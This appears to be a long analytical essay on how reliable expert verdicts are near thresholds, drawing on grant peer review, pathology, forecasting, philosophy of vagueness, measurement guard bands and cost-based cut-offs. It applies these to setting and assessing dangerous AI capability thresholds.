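Among 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score about 10 percentile points worse went with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, after allowing for the field and the applicant's earlier record. The scores were most informative among the best applications. Grants with scores near 0, the best possible, were expected to produce about 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1% than grants with scores near 10, while the difference between scores of 20 and 30 was only 0.0004. The scores did not help to predict which grants would lead to rarely cited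 papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded the opposite about NeurIPS, where reviewers seemed better at judging weaker papers.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because by then NIH seldom funded anything worse. When one grant had more citations than the median and another had fewer, the scores ranked the pair correctly only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

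These findings are compatible, because Fang and colleagues also found a downward trend, with about 100 fewer citations on average for every 10 percentile points. But citations varied widely between grants, with a standard deviation of 574 in the full set. With more than 100,000 grants, even a weak trend is easy to detect, but it is little help to a panel choosing between two applications near the funding line.

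Fang and colleagues describe most applications with scores from 3 to 20 as indistinguishable in the citations they produce. Their test supports this for neighbouring scores but not for the whole range. They asked whether grants with a given score did significantly better than those with every worse score. Grants scoring 3 would fail that test if they did not do significantly better than grants scoring 4, even if they did clearly better than grants scoring 20. The trend they report implies a difference of about 160 citations between scores of 3 and 20. They suggest that NIH could fund applications in the top 20% at random, but whether that is a good idea depends on how much of this difference would be lost.

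Neither analysis can show how well panels recognise bad applications, because NIH did not fund most of the applications with poor scores and nobody knows what those projects would have produced. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can separate sound applications from seriously flawed ones, but the data on funded grants do not test this.

### When confident forecasts fail

Political experts' forecasts have proved unreliable even when the experts were extremely confident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts and reported in a 2005 book that events they had called impossible often happened and events they had called certain often did not. A decision-maker who doubted only the forecasts in the middle of the probability scale would have trusted many that turned out to be wrong.

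The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for trusting expert intuition, which Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. The expert's field must contain regular patterns that people can learn, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback. Long-range political forecasting largely lacks both, because situations seldom repeat closely and a forecaster may wait years to learn whether she was right. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite Tetlock's later work, in which selected forecasters who used structured methods and regular calibration did much better, so overconfidence in such forecasting is not inevitable.

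The two conditions concern whole fields, but they may also help explain differences between cases within a field. Atypia raises the risk of cancer without making it certain, so a patient's later health seldom shows whether a pathologist was right to call a sample atypia. A missed invasive cancer is more likely to be discovered. Pathologists may therefore get the least feedback on the cases where they most need it. In Elmore and colleagues' study, pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the reference 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. This fits the idea that practice helps, although more skilled pathologists may also attract more cases.

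### Judgements of AI capabilities

Experts who judge AI capabilities get little feedback on their accuracy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI systems will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and found that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. People with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

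Experts' answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, which the researchers checked and revised.

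Unlike someone forecasting a date, a specialist judging whether an existing model has crossed a capability threshold can test the model. But measuring the specialist's errors would require knowing the correct answer for each model, and no test directly shows whether someone could carry out an attack with a model's help.

Experts can agree fairly well on narrower questions about AI systems. Goldfarb and colleagues asked specialists to rate AI-written answers about the news using detailed written standards. Agreement between pairs of experts was 0.69 to 0.83 on source quality and 0.72 on neutrality, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures don't measure whether the ratings were accurate. The researchers also work with Forum AI, a company that builds automated evaluations from expert judgement, so they have an interest in showing that the method works.

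### Which fields are reliable at which end

Among these fields, only breast pathology shows reliable verdicts on clear cases at both ends. The table compares the evidence.

| Field | Clearly below the limit | Clearly above the limit | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies (atypia or DCIS?) | 97% right on benign samples | 99.5% right on invasive cancers | 83% right on atypia, 87% on DCIS |
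| NeurIPS papers | Scores weakly related to citations | Scores unrelated to citations | Many reversals between committees |
| NIH grants | Unknown, since most weak applications got no money | The best scores predict more citations | Scores barely separate individual grants |
| Long-range political forecasts | Events called impossible often happened | Events called certain often failed to happen | No comparable figures |
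| Dangerous AI capabilities | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. The biopsy figures group cases by the reference diagnosis, while the political forecasting figures group them by what the experts predicted. The scores for papers and grants come from the reviewers themselves, so an ordinary paper may score high because its reviewers happened to like it. NIH panels show some reliability among the best-scored grants, and NeurIPS reviewers may show a little among the worst-scored papers.

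Breast pathologists also have a different task from the experts in the other fields. They classify tissue already on the slide, whereas grant reviewers and political forecasters predict events that depend on much more than the evidence in front of them. Assessing an AI model involves both judging test results and predicting what people could do with the model.

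## When the limit itself is vague

When two pathologists disagree about a slide, they may see different things in the tissue, or they may see the same things but set the boundary between benign tissue and atypia in different places. The calculations so far covered only the first kind, because they fixed the limit at exactly 50. Many real limits are less exact. A ferry may sail only if it is seaworthy, but nobody has specified how much rust makes it unseaworthy.

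The philosopher Timothy Williamson draws the same distinction in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, using the sentence "Jack is bald". The sentence may be true in one situation and false in another because Jack has more hair in the second, which Williamson calls a worldly difference. Or Jack's hair may be the same in both, but people in the second situation use "bald" a little more strictly, which he calls a semantic difference.

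Measurement helps only when the uncertainty is about the case rather than about the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who is borderline obese when people judge him by eye. His mother may settle the question by weighing and measuring him. He is an "absolute" borderline case only if no possible inquiry could settle it.

To see how the two kinds of uncertainty combine, suppose the limits that competent speakers would draw are spread around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The table gives the chance that a case scored 55 falls below the limit, first for a sharp limit at 50 and then for the limit a randomly chosen speaker would draw. Every true value is again equally likely before the case is scored.

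| Standard deviation of the expert's errors | Sharp limit | Vague limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 31% | 33% |
| 5 points | 16% | 24% |
| 1 point | Under 0.1% | 16% |
| 0 points | 0% | 16% |

The vagueness of the limit hardly matters until the expert's errors are small. It then accounts for almost all the remaining doubt, and measuring more accurately no longer helps. The remaining 16% could be a chance of being wrong or only the share of speakers who would disagree, depending on what vagueness is.

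### Williamson's margin for error

Williamson defends the epistemic view, on which vague words have sharp limits that we cannot find. According to *Précis of "Vagueness"* (Williamson 1997), a statement about a borderline case is true or false, but we cannot know which. On this view, for example, every childhood has a last day. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, observes that anyone who holds this view must give a reason to believe in these limits and explain why nobody can locate them.

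The reason for believing in a sharp limit comes from logic. A one-day-old human is a child. If anyone who is a child today is still a child tomorrow, then a person 36,500 days old, or about a hundred years, is also a child. That conclusion is false, so the claim about today and tomorrow must be false too. In standard logic, this means there is some day when a person is a child but the next day is not. Philosophers who reject the sharp limit usually have to revise the logic, and Williamson thinks the drawbacks of doing so are too great.

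Williamson's explanation of why we cannot find the limit starts from ordinary perception. In *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), he imagines someone looking from a distance at a clock with a single hand and no markings. If the hand points to 4 o'clock and she can't distinguish positions within five minutes of each other, the most she can know is that the time shown is between 3.55 and 4.05. This illustrates the margin-for-error principle, which says that we can know something is true of a case only if it is also true of all sufficiently similar cases.

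In the numerical example, the expert's errors have no maximum size, so someone has to decide which ones are too rare to count. If the margin is 20 points, which covers about 95% of her errors, she can know that a case is above 50 only if its true value is above 70. If the true value is between 50 and 70, she may correctly say "above", but she doesn't know that the case is above 50.

The principle also implies that some cases must be unknowable, whatever the width of the margin. 3:16 AM's *Why Williamson’s Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* explains the central step in plain language. Applied to the expert, the argument runs as follows:

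1. Arrange cases in a row from a true value of 90 down to 10, with each so close to the next that the expert cannot tell them apart.
2. She knows that the case at 90 is above the limit.
3. If she knows that a case is above the limit, the next case down must be above it too. Otherwise she could easily have been wrong, and a belief that could easily have been wrong is not knowledge.
4. Suppose she could know, of every case above the limit, that it is above.
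5. Then she knows this of the case at 90, so the next case is above the limit, so she knows this too, and so on down the row. The case at 10 would then be above the limit, which is false.
6. The supposition in step 4 is therefore wrong, and at least one case is above the limit without her being able to know it.

This argument relies on her inability to tell neighbouring cases apart, so an exact measurement would seem to defeat it. For vague words, Williamson therefore keeps the case fixed and varies the language. How people use "bald" determines what it means, and differences in usage too small for anyone to notice would have moved its limit. If Jack is only just bald, someone who calls him bald is right, but if usage had been slightly stricter, they would have said the same thing and been wrong. Even perfect information about Jack's scalp does not remove that possibility, so nobody can know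 whether someone right at the boundary is bald.

This explanation requires a nearby situation in which the same words are false, but the philosopher Juhani Yli-Vakkuri found a sentence for which no such situation exists. Suppose again that Jack is only just bald, and take the sentence "If people use 'bald' in such-and-such a way, then Jack is bald", where "such-and-such" stands for a full description of actual usage. We don't know that this sentence is true, because we don't know whether Jack is bald. Yet no change in usage could make it false. If usage were different, the first part would be false, and logicians count a conditional with a false first part as true. If usage were the same, "bald" would mean the same and Jack would still be bald.

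Williamson concedes that the simplest form of his principle fails for this sentence, but argues that it can still explain our ignorance indirectly. The first part of the sentence is not in doubt, so we don't know only whether Jack is bald, and possible shifts in usage explain why. He hopes to treat other complex sentences the same way, by tracing their vagueness to their simple parts. This seems enough for threshold decisions, which usually depend on simple statements such as "this ferry is seaworthy", but it makes the principle less general.

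Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, makes a related objection to the principle as applied outside vague language. If a quantity has the same value in all similar situations, it isn't on the other side of the limit in any of them, and Williamson's argument fails. The error rates in the numerical example don't depend on who is right, because they come from variation in the expert's scores, not from the fact that the true value might have been different.

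### If there is no fact of the matter

The main alternative is that borderline cases have no correct verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who attributed vagueness to speakers' unsettled habits of language. For example, a man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no investigation could reveal whether he is tall, because speakers have never settled whether the word applies at that height. We should expect many such cases when something unfamiliar appears, since people don't develop criteria for decisions they have never had to make.

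The two views have many of the same implications for a decision-maker. Someone who admits that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" can't also claim to know that it is seaworthy. She also shouldn't pay for further inspections if the ferry's condition is already clear and only the meaning of "seaworthy" is in doubt.

On the epistemic view, an expert who calls the ferry seaworthy may be mistaken, even if nobody could ever discover it, and the 16% in the table can be treated as a risk of error. If there is no fact about whether the ferry is seaworthy, 16% is only the share of speakers who would draw the line elsewhere. The expert's verdict is then partly a choice about how to apply the word "seaworthy". A marine engineer has no special authority to make that choice, so whoever is responsible for the passengers should make it openly.

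Neither view affects how likely the ferry is to sink. If the engineer can estimate that probability, the decision-maker can act on it without settling whether the ferry counts as seaworthy. This is another reason to ask experts for an estimate instead of a verdict. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* gives an example of what can go wrong with a verdict, in which a speaker finds a fruit tree and can tell her listener about it only by hooting or yelping. For some trees, either sound is about equally likely to mislead the listener. The difficulty comes from having only two signals, not from ignorance about the tree, so a richer language would presumably remove it.

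It is also easy to conclude too soon that a question has no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a snake's tail begins where the rib cage ends, even though "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question about words. Before accepting that a case is "just a matter of definition", a decision-maker should ask whether any further test could change a well-informed person's mind.

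### Whether an uncertainty band only moves the problem

One response to borderline cases is an uncertainty band, a range of scores within which the decision-maker treats no verdict as established. With a limit of 50, she might treat scores below 40 as "below", scores above 60 as "above", and scores from 40 to 60 as unsettled. The obvious objection is that the edges of the band are also vague, just as it is no clearer when twilight begins than when night does. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Adding a further category between "unsettled" and "above" would only create more vague edges.

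Williamson's principle leads to the same difficulty. With a margin of 20 points, the expert knows that a case at 71 is above the limit. But for all she can tell, its true value could be anywhere from 51 to 91, and she would know that it is above the limit only if the value were above 70. If all those values are equally likely, the chance that she knows is only slightly better than even. To know that she knows, she would need a case above 90, which adds a second margin of 20 points. In the clock example, if the hand can point only to whole minutes, she knows that the time is between 3.55 and 4.05 only when the hand is at exactly 4.00. She cannot rule out any of the eleven positions in that range, so on her own evidence the chance that she knows this is 1 in 11.

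Philosophers disagree about whether these levels go on forever. Williamson argues that, under one assumption about how "clearly" works, any word that is vague at the second level is vague at every higher level, though he does not endorse the assumption. Mahtani argues against the assumption and suggests that vagueness could stop at any level, because the margin can vary between cases. A decision-maker does not need to settle this dispute, since one further level is enough to make the edges of her band uncertain.

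If she defines the band by scores, however, its edges are not vague. A score of 59 is inside the band and 61 is outside. An objector can still say that the edges are arbitrary and that a small error can push a case across one. A common reply is that such mistakes do less harm, because the actions on either side of an edge are more alike than the two original actions.

Whether this is true depends on the middle action. Suppose a higher score means a ferry is in worse condition, and a ferry with a true value above 50 is unseaworthy. The ordinary action is to let the ferry sail, and the cautious one is to withdraw it from service. As before, the penalty is 20 for letting an unseaworthy ferry sail and 1 for withdrawing a seaworthy one. For ferries scored between 40 and 60, the authority might allow sailing only in calm weather with fewer passengers. Suppose the penalty for this is 8 if the ferry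 is unseaworthy and 0.4 if it is seaworthy.

The table gives the extra penalty for choosing the wrong one of the two neighbouring actions at each edge. "Too lax" means choosing the less cautious action for an unseaworthy ferry, and "too strict" means choosing the more cautious action for a seaworthy one.

| Middle action | Too lax at 40 | Too strict at 40 | Too lax at 60 | Too strict at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
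| Sail with restrictions | 12 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Stay in port until examined | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sail as usual until examined | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

With restricted sailing, the reply is correct. The band divides the original penalties of 20 and 1 between its two edges, so a mistake at either edge carries a smaller penalty than it would at a single cut-off.

But if the ferry has to stay in port, and the delay is as bad as withdrawing it, crossing 60 changes nothing and crossing 40 makes the full difference. The authority has in effect moved its single cut-off from 50 to 40. That may be a sensible precaution, but decisions near the cut-off matter as much as before. Letting the ferry sail as usual moves the cut-off to 60 instead. How drastic a middle action is can also depend on how long it lasts. A day in port for an inspection causes little disruption, while an investigation with no end date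 may cause as much as withdrawal. An emergency closure could even be worse than either original action if it strands passengers who would have had a replacement service after a planned withdrawal.

### Precise lines and vague standards

Lawmakers often avoid vagueness by drawing a precise line and accepting that it is arbitrary. Voters must be at least 18, whether or not they are mature, and drivers must obey a speed limit as well as drive carefully. These rules do not establish where maturity begins or careful driving ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. But someone who openly adopts that meaning for a particular purpose no longer has to defend eighteen as the point where childhood really ends.

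Some lines are still better than others. A line through the borderline cases departs less from a word's ordinary meaning than one through the clear cases. A voting age of 17 or 19 might work as well as 18, but a voting age of 40 would exclude many people who are clearly mature. Simplicity also matters, because people have to remember and apply the rule.

With a precise line, officials can usually reach the same verdict, and people can tell in advance whether they are complying. But the measured quantity can diverge from what matters. For example, a common rule counts anyone with a body mass index above 30 as obese. The index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, so a man 1.8 metres tall passes that point at just over 97 kilograms, whether his weight is mostly fat or mostly muscle.

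The formula for the expert's errors also shows when a precise line is worth this drawback. Suppose officials measure a proxy exactly, but it differs from what matters by a random amount with a standard deviation of *m*. The chance that the rule misclassifies a case at distance *d* from the limit is Φ(−*d*/*m*). For a case 10 points from the limit, this is 2% if *m* is 5 and 25% if *m* is 15. The expert in the numerical example, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, misjudges 16% of such cases. A loose proxy can therefore be less accurate than an imperfect expert, although officials who use it reach more consistent verdicts. Their mistakes are also harder to notice, because every official who applies the rule makes the same ones.

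People can also adjust their behaviour to the line. A driver who stays just under the speed limit in thick fog obeys it but defeats its purpose. For this reason, many legal systems also prohibit careless driving. The speed limit makes most cases easy to decide, and the vague standard covers dangerous driving within the limit.

### What counts as "significantly" helping

AI companies face the same choice when they write capability thresholds, such as those for models that "significantly" help amateurs with biological weapons. Suppose that in an uplift study, 25% of amateurs complete a set of laboratory tasks without the model and 40% complete it with the model. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −3 to 33 percentage points. With 5,000 in each group, it would run from about 13 to 17. The larger study would measure the improvement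 much more precisely, but it would not show whether 15 points counts as "significant" help under the threshold.

The threshold concerns whether a model's help is large enough to justify stronger safeguards, and statistical significance does not answer that either. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and with enough participants even a one-point improvement would qualify. Before such models existed, few people had reason to decide how much help would justify stronger safeguards, so specialists may have no settled usage to consult.

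Two specialists might therefore agree on everything the study shows and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. The company could check for this by asking each of them how much the model helps and, separately, how much help would count as significant. If it asks only whether the model has crossed the threshold, the specialists may have different thresholds in mind, and averaging their answers would mix disagreement about the model with disagreement about the threshold.

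A company could instead write a number into the threshold, such as an improvement of 20 percentage points on a named set of tasks. Specialists could then check the result, and any later change to the number would be visible. But a model might help greatly with the one step that stops most amateurs while barely changing their average score, or it might raise their scores on tasks that have little to do with a real attack. Developers might also focus on keeping the improvement under 20 points. The vague phrase keeps attention on the danger itself, but it lets a company with a commercial interest in releasing its model judge the borderline cases.

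As with speeding and careless driving, a company could combine the two. A result of 20 points or more would trigger the safeguards automatically, and specialists could not waive them. Below 20 points, specialists could still require the safeguards if they judged that the model significantly helped. This would protect against a proxy that understates the danger, but it would lead to some unnecessary safeguards where the proxy overstates it.

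## How the costs of error set the cut-off and the safety margin

In the numerical example, a missed crossing costs 20 units and a false alarm costs 1. A decision-maker who sets the cut-off at a score of 50, where a case is equally likely to be above or below the limit, ignores this difference. With these costs, she should take the cautious action even in many cases that are probably harmless.

### The cost-based cut-off

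Let *p* be the probability that a case is above the limit. The ordinary action then has an expected cost of 20 × *p*, and the cautious action has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*). The cautious action is cheaper when *p* is greater than 1/21, or about 4.8%. For any pair of costs, she should act cautiously when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crossing)

Equal costs give a cut-off of 50%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both changes nothing.

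Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for any choice between two classes and illustrates it with credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 4%, so it will refuse many large payments that are most likely legitimate.

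Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose a company counts the revenue it loses through an unnecessary delay as a cost of 1 and the revenue from releasing on time as a benefit of 1. Counting the same money twice doubles the apparent cost of a false alarm and raises the cut-off from 4.8% to 9.1%.

The rule also works in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more, but not if it was lower. His choice implies that he thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A decision-maker who can't put a number on how bad either error is can therefore ask herself at what probability she would change her decision.

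### When ruling out is enough

With a cut-off of 4.8%, the decision-maker takes the same action whether the probability that a case is above the limit is 20%, 50% or 80%, so she doesn't need to know whether it is more likely to be above or below. The expert only has to separate the cases that are very unlikely to be above the limit from all the others, and may be able to do that even if his verdicts near the limit are no better than chance.

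Doctors in one Swedish emergency department were good at judging how likely patients with chest pain were to have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt*, studied 1,151 of these patients. After seeing each patient's history, heart tracing and first blood test, a doctor chose one of four levels of suspicion. The condition was present in 81% of the "obvious" cases, 41% of those with "strong" suspicion, 6% of those with "low" suspicion and none of the 441 with "no suspicion".

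The table applies the penalties of 20 and 1 to four ways of using these judgements.

| Patients the hospital investigates | Number investigated | Cases missed | False alarms | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Obvious" only | 21 | 129 | 4 | 2,584 |
| "Obvious" and "strong" | 271 | 26 | 151 | 671 |
| All except "no suspicion" | 710 | 0 | 564 | 564 |
| Everyone | 1,151 | 0 | 1,005 | 1,005 |

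A hospital that investigated only patients who were more likely than not to have the condition would stop after the first row and miss 129 of the 146 cases. The best policy relies only on the doctors being able to recognise patients who give no cause for suspicion. Mokhtari and colleagues think the doctors overestimated the danger in the "strong" group, but this wouldn't affect the decision, because 41% is far above the cut-off.

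The doctors may look slightly better here than they were, because the final diagnoses depended partly on the same blood test and the researchers did not check them independently. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* reports less favourable results from 840 patients, excluding those with worrying heart tracings and those the treating doctor wanted to admit. Only 2.7% of the remaining patients had the condition, and the clinicians' discrimination was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. With just 23 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77. The average risk of 2.7% is still below the 4.8% cut-off, so sending these patients home would be right on average, but the clinicians were poor at finding the exceptions.

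The expert's low probabilities have to be accurate. Saying 40% when the true figure is 70% doesn't change the decision, but saying 2% when the true figure is 8% leads the decision-maker to take the wrong action. Political experts who called events "impossible" that often happened would fail this requirement, however accurate their other probabilities were.

She also has to give low probabilities often enough to be useful. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* compares two statistical methods for finding chest pain patients with a risk below 2%. The first method selected 1,670 patients, of whom 1.7% had the condition, and the second selected 244, of whom 1.6% had it. Both were accurate, but the first could spare far more people unnecessary tests.

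Checking an expert's accuracy at the low end takes many cases. Suppose 1 in 21 of the cases an expert calls "very unlikely" are actually above the limit. A sample of those cases must include at least 62 before the chance of finding none above the limit falls below 5%. An emergency department sees that many patients in a few days, but specialists who assess dangerous AI capabilities have no comparable record.

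### From a probability to a safety margin

If the expert reports a score instead of a probability, the decision-maker has to find the score that corresponds to 4.8%. If every true value was equally likely beforehand, the chance that a case is above the limit of 50 is Φ((score − 50)/10), where 10 is the standard deviation of the expert's errors. This chance reaches 4.8% at a score of about 33, so the safety margin is almost 17 points, or 1.67 standard deviations.

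| Score | Chance of being above 50 | Expected cost of the ordinary action | Expected cost of the cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 2.3% | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 33.3 | 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 16% | 3.17 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 50% | 10.00 | 0.50 |

Moving the cut-off to 33 creates a new group of close calls, because the expert can't reliably tell a case at 31 from one at 36. But the two actions have almost the same expected cost near the cut-off, so the choice between them matters little. Taking the cautious action at a score of 30 costs about half a unit more than taking the ordinary one, while taking the ordinary action at 50 costs 9.5 units more than taking the cautious one.

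The margin would be different if some true values were more common than others. Suppose the true values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10. If they centre on 30, a high score is often due to error, and the score that corresponds to the 4.8% cut-off rises to 46. If they centre on 50, the score for the same cut-off falls to 26. A decision-maker who wants to use the narrower margin needs good reason to think that the new case resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if each new AI model is more capable than the last.

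### Guard bands and who bears the risk

Measurement specialists have used such safety margins for decades. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for accrediting laboratories, compares several rules. The table applies them to the numerical example and adds the cost ratio at which each would be right.

| Rule | Margin in error sizes | Cut-off | Highest chance that an accepted case is above 50 | Missed crossing to false alarm |
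|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma rule | 3 | 20 | 0.1% | 740 to 1 |
| ILAC's 2009 rule | 2 | 30 | 2.3% | 43 to 1 |
| ISO 14253-1, 2017 version | 1.66 | 33 | 4.8% | 20 to 1 |
| Simple acceptance | 0 | 50 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| "Uncritical" rule | −2 | 70 | 97.7% | 1 to 43 |

The third rule, from an international standard for inspecting manufactured parts, almost exactly matches the cost-based cut-off in the example. Its designers aimed for a risk of at most 5%, which happens to be close to 1 in 21. According to OIML, an earlier version of the standard used a margin of two error sizes. The change to the current margin halved the implied cost of a missed crossing relative to a false alarm, whether or not anyone intended it.

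OIML calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, after whoever each mistake usually harms. Simple acceptance, which puts the cut-off at the limit, is also known as "shared risk". Moving the cut-off to the cautious side of the limit lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's.

Police and sports authorities put the margin on the other side, because they want clear evidence of an offence before they punish anyone. In OIML's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and a radar device has an error size of 2% of the reading. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the reading is at least about 107 km/h. That margin would be right if fining an innocent driver were 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go. The World Anti-Doping Agency adds 1.645 error sizes to its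 limits, which corresponds to treating a false finding against an athlete as 19 times as bad as a missed offence.

ILAC argues that a laboratory's customer takes the risk of a wrong verdict because the customer specifies the decision rule. This is reasonable if the customer also suffers when the verdict is wrong. But a factory that orders a test of its own waste water doesn't bear most of the harm if the test fails to detect that a threshold has been crossed, and neither does an AI company that tests its own model. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk from AI is acceptable.

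ILAC also expects the laboratory and the customer to agree on the rule before any measurement, since a reading of 40 in the numerical example would pass under simple acceptance and fail under the 2017 standard. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies may be less tempted to rationalise a risk if they have already said how much risk they will accept.

A rule can limit the risk for each case or only the average risk. OIML describes a manufacturer who wants no more than 0.1% of its ball bearings to be faulty and still pass inspection. Because most bearings are well within the limit, a margin of 1.3 error sizes is enough. But a bearing whose reading is right at the cut-off has roughly a 3% chance of being faulty. ILAC warns that an instrument can pass a test with an average risk of 2% even though its individual risk is close to 50%. A manufacturer who ships thousands of bearings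 can rely on the average, but a company making a single high-stakes decision needs to know the risk in that case.

### Sudden and proportional harm

So far, a missed crossing has cost 20 units whether the true value is 51 or 90. If the harm instead grows in proportion to the distance past the limit, mistakes about borderline cases are much cheaper. With the cut-off at the limit, the expected harm from misjudging a case at distance *d* above it is then proportional to:

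*d* × Φ(−*d* / *e*)

The expert is often wrong close to the limit, but those errors do little harm. Her errors become rarer and more harmful as the distance from the limit grows. If *e* is the error size, as before, the expected harm (the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do) is greatest at a distance of 0.75*e*, where it equals 0.17*e*.

The table compares a sudden harm of 20 units with a harm that grows by 1 unit for each point above the cut-off of 50. The two harms are equal at a true value of 70.

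| True value | Chance of a missed crossing | Expected cost of sudden harm | Expected cost of proportional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 46% | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 31% | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 57.5 | 23% | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 16% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 70 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The benefit of a more precise expert also depends on the type of harm. If her error size falls from 10 points to 5, the worst expected cost of proportional harm falls from 1.7 to 0.85. With sudden harm, the range in which she often errs becomes narrower, but she still misses nearly half of the cases just above the limit, so each case there has an expected cost of almost 10.

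A safety margin is still needed when harm is proportional, because a case with a borderline score may not really be borderline. A case scored 45 has about a 7% chance of really being above 60. If a false alarm still costs 1, the two actions have equal expected costs at a score of 40, which makes the margin 10 points instead of 17.

### Which kind of harm fits dangerous capabilities

The strongest reason to expect proportional harm from an AI model is that the model changes the probability of an attack, which can rise gradually even though an attack either happens or doesn't. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. Would-be attackers also differ in skill and get stuck at different steps, so a slightly better model may help only a few more of them. Harm from cybercrime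 may grow even more steadily, since a tool that makes many criminals a little more productive causes a little more damage.

The limit itself may also be a convention. If specialists can't agree on what counts as "significant" help, harm probably doesn't rise sharply at exactly the limit a company chose.

However, an attack that requires many steps may become feasible quite quickly. Suppose it has ten necessary steps, and an amateur has the same chance of completing each one. If a model raises that chance from 70% to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises from 3% to 35%. This rise is steep but continuous, though an expert with a large error may be unable to distinguish it from a sudden jump. If the harm in the numerical example rises from 0 to 20 over just 5 points, the best cut-off is between 35 and 36, close to the cut-off of 33 for sudden harm.

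A true jump is more plausible when a capability can sustain its own growth. Suppose each improvement an AI system makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9 further improvements of the same size. The process then stops after about ten improvements for each one at the start. If the average is even slightly above 1, the process continues until something else limits it. It is uncertain whether AI research would behave like this, but if it did, a small error in estimating the average could matter a great deal, because it could put a system on the wrong side of 1.

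A missed crossing is sometimes worse because its consequences cannot be undone. For example, a company cannot recall a model once anyone can download it. This makes the harm larger at every level of capability, but does not by itself create a jump in harm.

A decision-maker may also suspect a sudden jump in harm without knowing where it is. If its position is uncertain by 5 points in either direction, independently of the expert's 10-point error, the combined error is √(100 + 25), or about 11 points, and the best cut-off falls from 33 to 31. When harm rises suddenly, doubt about where it does so is therefore a reason for a wider safety margin.

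For most dangerous capabilities, harm seems more likely to rise gradually, though perhaps steeply, than to appear suddenly. Planning for sudden harm may still be sensible because it adds relatively few false alarms. If cases are spread evenly across true values from 0 to 100, lowering the cut-off from 40 to 33 means treating about 12 more of every 100 harmless cases as dangerous.

### When the costs are guesses

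Nobody has measured the 20-to-1 ratio, and for many decisions such a ratio can't be measured. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that the gains and losses from correct and incorrect medical decisions are usually unknown and impossible to measure. Koessler and colleagues say that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and that someone also has to decide how to weigh possible harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards. A cut-off as precise as 4.8% can therefore suggest that we know more than we do.

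One answer is to check how much the decision changes as the ratio changes. The table assumes sudden harm and, again, equal numbers of cases at every true value from 0 to 100.

| Missed crossing to false alarm | Cut-off as a probability | Cut-off as a score | Harmless cases treated as dangerous | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 to 1 | 17% | 40 | 21% | 1.8% |
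| 10 to 1 | 9% | 37 | 28% | 0.8% |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 33 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27 | 47% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19 | 62% | 0.01% |

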